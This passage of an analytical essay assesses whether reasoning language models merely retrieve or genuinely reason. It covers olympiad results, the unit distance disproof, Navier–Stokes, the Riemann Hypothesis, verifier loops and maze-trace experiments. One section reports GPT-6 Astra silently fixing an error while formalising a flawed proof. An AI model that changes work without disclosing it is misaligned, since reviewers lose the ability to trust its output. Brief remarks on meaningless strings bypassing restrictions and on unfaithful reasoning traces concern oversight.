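| Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO graders, according to press reports |
| Four models tested by an investor, Deedy Das | 42 each | Agents built on Claude |
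| Claude Fable 5, in the AutoFyn study | 42 | Another AI model, with three past IMO medalists reviewing its audits |

Gold required 29 points, and seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* cites the two Chinese companies as the source for their own results and quotes no IMO official. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and Xiaohongshu said the rules strictly prohibited human intervention. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that much of the press treated Das's four results as equivalent to the officially graded ones.

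Grading by language models is not equivalent to human grading, because the models still make mistakes. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report that NVIDIA's entry solved four problems completely but got only one point each on Problems 3 and 6, for a total of 30. The system's own verifiers and a separate jury of models both estimated about 32, and the whole difference came from those two problems. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot, and checking the verifiers against the jury would not have revealed it.

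The *AutoFyn* result has somewhat better safeguards. According to *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), the problems were released after every tested model's training cutoff, and a proof earned seven points if complete and zero otherwise. Weaker models never solved Problem 3 in eighteen runs. Scores also depended on the harness, with GLM 5.2 averaging 20.7 points in its developer's own coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn.

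Formal proofs avoid the problem of unreliable graders. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (October 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Kimi K3 each solved Lean versions of all six IMO problems inside a harness with separate stages for solving, reviewing and verifying. The researchers tested their own system, which, like AlphaProof, relies on an external verifier, so the result does not show what a model can do alone.

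### Coverage, search and timing

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that reasoning models improve steadily in mathematics and coding because people or programs can check the results, which provides a clear training signal. He argued that a model doesn't have to learn a general way of reasoning and instead absorbs enough examples of what the steps look like to stitch together a plausible solution.

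How companies built the gold-level systems partly supports him. Luong and Lockhart gave Gemini access to a curated collection of good solutions and general hints about IMO problems. They do not say whether the model could consult the collection while it worked. Moshkov and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Nemotron on about 415,000 examples generated from fewer than 16,000 problems from the Art of Problem Solving, an online community for contest mathematics. Both systems therefore had dense coverage of olympiad techniques.

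However, coverage alone cannot explain the timing. Decades of published solutions were as available in March 2025 as in July, and the models that scored under 5% had presumably trained on many of them. Developers must have changed how they trained or ran the models. Google reported training with new reinforcement learning methods that drew on theorem-proving data, and running the model so that it explores several solutions in parallel and combines them.

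Running a model many times can raise its score a great deal even if the model itself does not improve. Suppose it finds a correct proof in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 384 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁸⁴ ≈ 0.98.

Nemotron started each problem with 384 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and Petrov and colleagues found that models often tried the same wrong strategy every time, so NVIDIA's team split the attempts among three versions of the model and eight prompts that suggested different strategies. The system also had to identify the good proofs, so Nemotron models judged each proof sixteen times to decide whether to accept it. If none passed, the system used the criticisms to revise the best ones, for up to eight rounds.

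Gemini 2.5 Pro's results give a rough measure of what such a loop adds. The model averaged 10.3 points on the USAMO with single attempts. In July, researchers used it in a loop of checking and revision to solve five of the six IMO problems, although commenters on the coordinator's post noted that the researchers had suggested induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. The contests differ and the hints helped by an unknown amount, but much of the improvement between spring and summer probably came from better use of abilities that models already had.

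A proponent of approximate retrieval could accept all this and say that repeated sampling just gives a model more chances to retrieve the right steps. That reasonably explains how an unlikely success becomes likely, but it assumes that the model sometimes puts together a complete, correct argument for a previously unpublished problem, which is the ability in dispute.

The release dates make literal recall very unlikely, but the training data could still have included a similar problem. One commenter on the coordinator's post suspected this because Google's proof of Problem 1 took a less intuitive approach than most people would. The commenter did not identify any earlier problem, and without one, the unusual proof is at least as good a sign of an original approach as of a borrowed one.

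The failures don't settle the question either. Models from Google and OpenAI both missed Problem 6 in 2025, and Nemotron failed on Problems 3 and 6 in 2026. A system that relies on retrieval should fail on unfamiliar problems, but the third and sixth problems are usually the hardest for people too. Olympiads don't match familiar and unfamiliar problems for difficulty, so we can't tell from them whether the models failed because the problems were unfamiliar or because they were hard.

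Contest results are moderate evidence against the approximate retrieval view. Solving a new olympiad problem usually means combining known techniques in a way the solver has not seen, which Chollet thought retrieval could not do. But olympiad problems come from a well-explored area, and published solutions may already contain many of the useful combinations.

### Verdicts on olympiad proof

Neither Kambhampati nor Chollet predicted that language models would fail at olympiads, so gold medals do not refute a forecast of theirs. The clearest skeptical claims came from Petrov and colleagues, who were reporting test results, not defending the approximate retrieval view. Kambhampati and Valmeekam's group, however, made a general claim about self-criticism that applies to proofs.

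| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The reasoning models tested on the 2025 USAMO are far from capable of rigorous olympiad proof | Held |
| Existing training methods may be insufficient for such proofs | Untested |
| Models cannot improve their answers by criticizing them, unless they have trained on corrections | Untested |

The first claim was accurate about the models that Petrov and colleagues tested, but it soon stopped being true of language models in general. Their second claim was that substantial advances would be necessary. Google may have made such advances before July, since it reported new training methods, but it did not describe them in enough detail to settle whether they were substantial.

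The spring 2025 evidence on self-criticism favored the skeptics. Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini and Claude 3.7 grade the USAMO solutions, and even with a marking scheme and a correct solution, the two models inflated scores by up to about twentyfold. The models that wrote the solutions almost always claimed to have solved the problem. A year later, Nemotron's verifiers were much more accurate, and the system used their criticisms to revise its proofs. But its training data included about 68,000 examples of revising proofs and 236,000 of judging them. Kambhampati and Valmeekam's group had made an exception for models trained this way, so Nemotron's success does not contradict them.

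## Open mathematical problems

Unlike Olympiad problems, open problems have no known solutions. A model's solution to an open problem is stronger evidence against the approximate retrieval view the further it goes beyond what mathematicians had already published.

Research-level benchmarks do not measure whether a model can solve open problems. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from the research organization Epoch AI, uses questions whose writers already know the answers, so even a perfect score would not be a discovery. Tests with known answers have also become too easy for the strongest models. OpenAI expanded its testing on open problems after its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (October 2026).

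### Four degrees of originality

| Step | What the solver adds | Does approximate retrieval allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a forgotten solution | A link between a question and a paper that already answers it | Yes, this is what the view predicts |
| Improving a known bound | A better example or number, found by a familiar kind of method | Yes, if something outside the model scores the attempts |
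| Combining known tools in a new way | An argument nobody has made, built from published parts | Only by luck for Kambhampati; not for Chollet |
| Introducing a new idea | A concept or technique that is not in the literature | No |

In Kambhampati's view, blending can produce new combinations but does not ensure that they are valid arguments. He would therefore expect long, correct proofs to appear only rarely and by chance, unless something else checks them. Chollet thought base models could not assemble new programs at all.

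Combining tools is hard to separate from introducing an idea, because choosing which tools to combine can be the idea. Mathematicians have disagreed about this in the best-documented case, the unit distance problem.

### Forgotten papers and scored guesses

In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the hundreds of open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, called the post "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers who had shared the claim deleted most of their posts.

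This was plainly retrieval, whether the papers came from GPT-5's training data or a search tool, and it was useful. The mathematician Terence Tao considers literature search the most immediate benefit of AI for mathematics, particularly where different authors use different words for the same thing.

Improving a bound requires a new result, but a computer can often check whether an attempt succeeds. Suppose the task is to place four points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A unit square gives four such pairs, and two unit equilateral triangles sharing a side give five. A short program can count the pairs and score the triangles higher without any understanding of geometry.

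In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs that construct candidate answers, a separate program scores the results, and the system passes the best ones back to the model to modify. Quanta Magazine reports that Tao and Google DeepMind used this method on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and rediscovered or improved the best known solutions. AlphaEvolve, like AlphaProof, is a generate-test loop, so it does not conflict with Kambhampati's view.

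### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The four-point puzzle is the smallest interesting case of this question. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by using a longer distance in the grid. In a large grid with spacing 1, a typical point has 4 neighbors at distance 1, but 8 at distance √5, 16 at √65 and 32 at √1,105. Since 65 is 5 × 13 and 1,105 is 5 × 13 × 17, each new prime factor doubles the count, provided the prime is one more than a multiple of 4. Shrinking the grid then turns the chosen distance into 1. But longer distances need larger grids, which limits the gain. The number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, and the extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows.

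Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, which would mean the exponent always approaches 1. The best upper bound, from 1984, is n^(4/3). Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem. In April 2026 Bloom put it on a list of the ten best Erdős problems, partly to correct the impression that the easier problems AI had been solving were typical.

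On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The company said the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics, and that the result came from testing it on a collection of Erdős problems.

### How the construction works

The points of a grid can stand for the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1, so the goal is a set of numbers with many such differences. The prime 5 supplies some, because it factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives

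(2 + i) / (2 − i) = (3 + 4i) / 5,

which has absolute value 1 since 3² + 4² = 5².

Erdős's construction keeps the Gaussian integers and uses more and more primes. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and moves to ever larger number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions by adding solutions of polynomial equations. The degree of a field measures how large the extension is. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the argument. In outline:

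1. Take a field of degree 2f in which a chosen prime, such as 101, splits into f pairs of factors, much as 5 splits into 2 + i and 2 − i.
2. Form products of these factors, with k + 1 options for each pair. There are (k + 1)^f products.
3. Some products do not correspond to actual numbers in the field. They fall into at most h classes, where h, the class number, measures how badly this goes wrong. One class must therefore contain at least (k + 1)^f / h products, and comparing these with one another gives at least that many numbers of absolute value 1.
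4. Treat the field's version of whole numbers, suitably rescaled, as a lattice in a space of many dimensions. Keep the lattice points inside a bounded region and project them onto the plane. Points that differ by one of the numbers from step 3 land exactly one unit apart.

This fails if h grows as fast as the number of products. Certain infinite sequences of fields, called class field towers, keep h below r^(2f) for a fixed r, which leaves at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f numbers of absolute value 1. If k is large enough, the arrangement has at most A^f points and at least B^f / 2 unit distances, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f. The number of unit distances then grows at least as fast as n to the power log B / log A, which is a fixed exponent above 1. If A were 100 and B were 110, the exponent would be about 1.02.

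The exponent in the simplified proof is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture. According to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon raised the exponent to 1.014114. The true exponent could still be anywhere from that value to 4/3.

### Where the tools came from

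Nearly every component of the proof had already been published. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used small primes that split and the counting argument in step 3 for a different purpose. Golod and Shafarevich had shown that infinite class field towers exist. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof needs. Other researchers had used such towers to construct error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings.

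Alon and colleagues consider it new to let the degree of the field grow without limit while counting numbers of absolute value 1. Sawin explains that an expert might have missed this step because the calculation gives exactly Erdős's bound for any fixed field, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters or that a sequence of fields would help.

The model's proof was harder than necessary. It used many primes, each with only two options per pair, and had to control how all of them split. After reading it, Sawin saw that a single prime was enough.

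### Checking the proof, and what OpenAI released

Outsiders have checked the proof thoroughly. OpenAI staff asked Daniel Litt, who knows the relevant number theory, to check the argument, and he says it did not take long to convince him. Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper, thinks checking went smoothly partly because the final argument is only a few pages long. Two teams have since written the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) has 14,831 lines and takes two older published theorems as given.

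Less is known about how the model found the proof. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated it in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI published an abridged chain of thought, a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had prepared with Codex. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that anyone could look at the chain of thought and that the model had reasoned as a person would, without Lean. The summary can show which ideas appeared, but not how many wrong turns the model took or whether the original text was coherent.

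The released text contains something like a reason for the approach. It includes the remarks that extreme arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, that this could be a source of counterexamples, and that "Number fields deserve a closer look." The number theorist Arul Shankar noticed that most of the text consists of attempts to disprove the conjecture, although most experts believed it.

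### Recombination or an original idea

None of the nine mathematicians called the proof a recombination. Shankar made the strongest claim for its originality, writing that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas, and then carrying them out to fruition". He called the idea beautiful and pointed to two changes of perspective, fixing the primes while the field varies and letting the fields form a tower.

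Bloom comes closest to a recombination account. He called the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalization of Erdős's, and thought AI would keep "pushing the existing technical machinery to its limit". He argued that people had missed it because a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove it, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to finish. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that if a group with the right expertise had been asked to look for a counterexample, they would have found one with about as much effort as they spent understanding the model's proof.

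Timothy Gowers proposed a way to measure the difference. He imagines giving an expert a series of hints, each written in as few bits as possible, until the expert can reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, since anyone could try all 2^k combinations. Ten bits mean about a thousand possibilities, and forty bits mean about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, "look for a counterexample" is about one bit, but it is a valuable hint because few people expected the conjecture to be false. Sawin suggested another hint, which is to try fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers, who says he is "speculating wildly", guesses that the whole series is fairly short, and much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof about distinct distances, which brought surprising new tools into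 the subject.

On this measure, combining tools and having a new idea differ in degree, which seems right. The measure also gives some support to the retrieval view, since a model with an enormous memory needs no hints about what is in the literature, and that helped more with the unit distance problem than it would with most. But memory does not explain why the model pursued an approach that experts had reason to dismiss, or how it fitted the pieces together correctly. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and found growing degrees too intimidating to pursue. He warned that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

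A later experiment supports Wood's view that the problem was easier than its reputation suggested. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and without internet access, that arrived at the same central approach after 15 rounds of exploration and produced a 22-page draft. The researchers ran it after the disproof was public, so they already knew the conjecture was false.

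When asked about the proof, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times," but he did not abandon his view. He placed approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, and closer to pattern matching. He had drawn a sharper contrast between retrieval and reasoning in 2023. A correct proof found without an external checker is harder to reconcile with his view than AlphaEvolve's results are.

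A single success also provides little evidence about reliability. Wood noted that the published result leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

### Navier–Stokes

The next major claim came on 8 September 2026, with OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI said that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. Clay's official statement of the problem allows such a force.

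This was a much larger operation than the unit distance proof. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model worked for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens on this problem alone. They could run code and read a cached copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff assigned groups of agents to different versions of the question, moved agents over from other problems, and used Codex to collect the best insights from each group and pass them on. Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars.

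The approach built on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which stacks infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade". The combined solution blows up, but the combined force was too rough to meet Clay's conditions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the remaining step was to build a similar cascade with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem statement, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The result is therefore a very difficult extension of a known method that the agents could look up.

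Contamination is also in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related equations and putting their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. OpenAI first said that its researchers and agents had not seen the work, but that it could not rule out that anonymized usage data had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had shown that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The company's statement is the only evidence outsiders have for this.

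GPT-6 Astra translated the result into Lean in another 17 hours, and Lean accepted it. This is good evidence for the theorem but weaker evidence that the written proof is correct, because a model may fix errors as it translates. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave Astra an incorrect proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, Astra silently corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof.

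They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes documents. For example, one estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while its closest Lean counterpart requires five and uses a different calculation. They do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Under its rules, a solution must be in print for at least two years before Clay considers it.

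### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI said most results came from one fixed procedure that used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important assumption in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a 1940s question about operator algebras.

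Even if each group answered a separate problem, the success rate would be about 9%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Researchers could use that list to help test the overlap claim by checking whether the failures cluster where published methods are scarce. OpenAI has released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten groups. It has not published the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

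Not all of the results have been checked. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. In late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but some to have serious errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, found that the papers he read cited other authors better than before.

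Nobody knows yet how many of the results are both correct and significant. But original results from models would remain rare only if almost the entire release were wrong, which is very unlikely given the share of results that have passed Lean's checks. Those checks don't establish whether a result matters or whether its formal statement matches the paper's claim.

### Yang–Mills and the Riemann Hypothesis

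On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a common assumption about how fast algorithms can be), and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically consistent. The Yang–Mills result is half of another Millennium problem. In November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed that the Lean version corresponds to the problem. The 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished, and the committee said it did not claim to understand it fully.

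Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, saw no fundamental obstacles in Balaban's program and thought ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. As with the unit distance problem, the model apparently advanced an approach that others had started, through sustained work and a wide range of techniques.

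On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that the mathematician Keith Devlin had suggested in 2024 might be beyond AI. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. On 21 November, two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the formal statement and the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, published four days later, still said that nobody outside the team had confirmed the statement, apparently overlooking the certificate. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, put his confidence at 98 or 99%.

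Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, he wrote, and supplied key steps that he could not yet explain well. This is the strongest sign so far that a model can contribute ideas as well as effort, but other mathematicians cannot tell how new those ideas are without a readable proof.

### Verdicts on original mathematics

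| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An original mathematical result from a language model is highly unlikely (Devlin) | Failed |
| Parts of mathematical discovery, perhaps including the Riemann Hypothesis, are beyond AI (Devlin) | Untested |

Devlin's first claim failed in May 2026. The unit distance proof answered a question that many mathematicians had worked on, and nobody had published the answer before. Experts outside OpenAI checked the proof. Because Devlin said "highly unlikely" rather than "impossible", a single success would not be decisive, but the later results make this one hard to dismiss as a fluke. He deserves some credit for allowing that a model might spot a pattern in the literature that people had missed, which is part of what this model did.

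His broader claim is harder to settle. If the Riemann proof stands, his example no longer separates people from AI, because the proof required both. Kambhampati and Chollet made no forecast about new theorems, but the results count against the part of their accounts that treats valid new combinations as accidental or impossible, at least for reasoning models.

It remains open whether a model can introduce an idea with no clear precedent. Witten has identified a good test, the unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles (the mass gap). He believes a model would have no earlier work comparable to Balaban's to build on, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

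## The retrieval-plus-verifier account of reasoning models

Kambhampati could accept the unit distance proof without giving up his view, because he already had an explanation for the success of reasoning models. He held that a language model guesses answers by approximate retrieval and a verifier separates the right ones from the wrong ones. He and Chollet have offered several versions of this explanation since 2024, which differ mainly in where the checking happens.

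| Date | Version | What checks the guesses | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | LLM-Modulo (Kambhampati's group) | Programs outside the model | Before an answer goes out |
| December 2024 | Chollet's reading of o3 | Another model | While the system works on the task |
| April 2025 | Compiled verifier (Kambhampati's group) | A program that can recognize right answers | During training only |
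| July 2026 | Intermediate tokens as memory cues (Kambhampati) | The same as in April 2025 | During training only |

### A verifier outside the model

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo in the same paper that said models cannot plan by themselves. It is a design for a larger program in which a language model does the guessing:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
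2. It translates the candidate into the formats that the checking programs need.
3. A set of critics examines the candidate. Hard critics, such as the plan validator VAL, test whether it is correct. Soft critics judge things like style, and can be language models themselves.
4. If every hard critic accepts the candidate, the program returns it.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again.

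The feedback can range from "try again" to a list of every error with suggested repairs. People help write the rules that the critics apply, but they don't take part in the loop.

Any plan the system outputs is correct by the critics' rules, however poor the model's guesses were, but whether it outputs a plan at all depends on the model. In the group's 2023 experiment, the validator's feedback raised GPT-4's success rate to 70% in Logistics and helped it far more on plain Blocksworld problems than on renamed ones. The validator was equally good in every case, but according to Kambhampati and his coauthors, GPT-4 had trouble producing plausible candidate plans for the renamed problems.

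They also tried the design on a travel-planning benchmark, where the best prompting methods succeeded 0.7% of the time with GPT-3.5. Adding automated critics improved results about sixfold within ten rounds, which would still be a success rate of only about 4%.

The 2024 paper anticipates the later versions of this account in two remarks. It says that plans that pass the critics would make good training data for improving the model's guesses, and a footnote adds that a language model could in principle learn to verify plans if no guarantees were required.

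### What a verifier can add

The calculation for Nemotron's repeated attempts applies to any generate-test loop. If the verifier never misses a correct answer, k independent guesses that are each right with probability p include at least one correct answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance that one guess is right | 100 guesses | 1,000 guesses | 10,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
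| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Practically 100% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A verifier can only select from the answers a model generates, so its usefulness depends on how often the model guesses correctly. If each guess has a 2% chance of being correct, adding a verifier turns a poor guesser into a good system. If the chance is one in a million, the system needs about 693,000 guesses to have an even chance of success.

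The six-step Blocksworld problem from earlier shows how small p is without any knowledge of planning. A program choosing at random among the legal actions would have 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 options at the six steps, so it would have a 1 in 216 chance of finding the shortest plan on each try. With 100 tries and a validator, it would succeed about 37% of the time. If a 20-step problem had about as many options per step and only one correct plan, the chance would be about 1 in 60 million per try, and the validator would be almost useless.

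The verifier also has to be accurate. If 2% of guesses are right and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, only about 29% of accepted answers are correct. This is why Kambhampati insists on sound verifiers and distrusts systems in which one language model checks another.

The hard part for the account is therefore explaining why p is high on new problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the renamed competition problems with one attempt at each, and OpenAI's model found the unit distance proof in one attempt. Unless these systems compared hidden attempts before answering, selection cannot explain either result, and the account has to attribute both to the quality of the guesses.

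### Chollet's reading of o3

In ARC Prize's December 2024 analysis, Chollet wrote that he suspected o3 searched through many chains of thought, which served as natural-language programs, guided by an evaluator model. He compared this to Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero uses to explore moves in board games. Chollet thought o3 had gone beyond retrieval because such a search can produce new programs. Kambhampati's group, however, has used the idea of a verifier to argue that reasoning models may not have gone beyond retrieval.

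Chollet saw a risk that o3's evaluator would go wrong on unfamiliar tasks. He also thought o3 was weaker than AlphaZero in that it depended on examples of reasoning labelled by experts, while AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. DeepSeek soon showed that reasoning models do not always need such examples by training R1-Zero without them.

ARC Prize reported that o3 wrote 33.5 million tokens on the 100 semi-private puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle and 5.7 billion with 1,024 samples, or about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings. The extra tokens therefore went to more samples rather than longer ones, which fits a system that writes many separate streams and then chooses among them. These figures do not show whether o3 searched within each stream or how it made the choice.

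Even with 1,024 samples per puzzle, o3 failed on about 9% of the public puzzles, which ARC Prize describes as straightforward for people. Either no sample contained the right answer or the system did not select it.

Chollet's account does not apply to R1, which has no evaluator when it answers. Kambhampati and colleagues make the same distinction, accepting that exploring several possibilities at answer time fundamentally changes a system but denying that further training does.

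### Compiling the verifier into the model

For models like R1, Kambhampati and colleagues place the verifier in training and call this a form of "train time LLM-Modulo". DeepSeek's answer-checking program acts as the critics, and its verdicts still shape what the model writes after training, when the program is no longer used. The group describes this as "compiling reasoning into retrieval", by analogy with translating a program into a form that a machine can run directly.

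The formula above shows why this works in stages. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question. If the model is right 2% of the time, about 28% of questions produce at least one correct output to learn from. If training raises the rate to 20%, about 97% of questions do. But if the model is right one time in a million at the start, a pass through 26,000 questions would probably produce no correct output. R1-Zero's starting accuracy was far higher, so its training had many correct outputs to select from.

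Kambhampati and colleagues give multiplication as an example of a problem that can grow without limit. A model trained on numbers of a certain length soon stops making good guesses as the numbers get longer. They argue that repeated training extends the range of lengths over which the guesses are good, which they call the "inference horizon". Distillation, in which developers train a second model on the first model's verified outputs, can extend it again. The second model sometimes matches or beats the first without any reinforcement learning of its own.

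The retrieval-plus-verifier account accurately describes how DeepSeek trained R1, but it explains less completely what the trained model does. The verifier's signal indicates only whether an answer was right, and many changes to the network could make right answers more common. The network might memorize more solutions, get better at recalling the right method, or learn to carry out a method more accurately. Calling the model's process "retrieval" assumes in advance which of these happened.

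### Intermediate tokens as memory cues

In July 2026, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that there is "no extra magic" in reasoning models. In his view, the intermediate tokens that a model writes before it answers jog its memory and do not describe a process of reasoning. He argued that it would make no sense for a language model to explain its reasoning step by step before giving the solution, because describing the reasoning is much harder than guessing the solution.

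This argument works for easy questions but not for long calculations. When a problem needs more computation than the model can do in generating one token, writing intermediate results is easier than guessing the answer outright, provided the model can use what it wrote.

His group states the memory-cue idea more precisely. For a task T, there may be some added text A such that

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

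Reasoning models have learned to write their own A. The formula does not require A to make sense to people, and the group points out that meaningless strings can also push models into giving answers their developers tried to prevent. The group suggests that the added text may work by making a problem more similar to those the model saw in training.

The inequality is very likely true of reasoning models, since they do better when they write intermediate tokens. But it would also be true if A were a correct calculation whose result the model then used. Because the inequality is compatible with both retrieval and reasoning, evidence for either has to come from experiments on the tokens themselves.

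### Mazes and irrelevant traces

The group's main experiment is by Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. They used mazes because a program can check every intermediate step. The task is to find a path from start to goal in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The classic search algorithm A* solves such mazes by keeping a list of cells to explore and always choosing the one with the lowest value of

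f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach cell n and h(n) estimates the number remaining. The researchers had A* write a line of text each time it added a cell to the list or finished with one. The resulting record is called a trace.

They then trained three small networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm. One network learned to write only the path. Another learned to write the correct A* trace and then the path. The third learned from swapped traces, in which each maze came with the trace of a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 new mazes that each network solved.

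| Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops, many long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Intermediate tokens made a huge difference, but whether they concerned the right maze hardly mattered. When the swapped network wrote a correct path, the trace before it was never valid. In a second set of networks, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, swapped traces led to 89.1% accuracy on new mazes of the same kind, compared with 56.2% for correct traces.

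Even networks trained on correct traces sometimes wrote incorrect ones. On mazes like those in training, between 2% and 19% of correct paths came after a trace that contained an error. DeepSeek-style reinforcement learning then improved the paths without improving the traces. For the network trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls, the share of paths that were correct rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of those correct paths that came after a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

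These results are good evidence that intermediate text can help a model without being a record of how it found the answer. An earlier New York University study, described in Quanta Magazine, found that models could sometimes use strings of dots instead of a readable chain of thought. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, also doubts that reinforcement learning encourages models to write faithful accounts of their reasoning.

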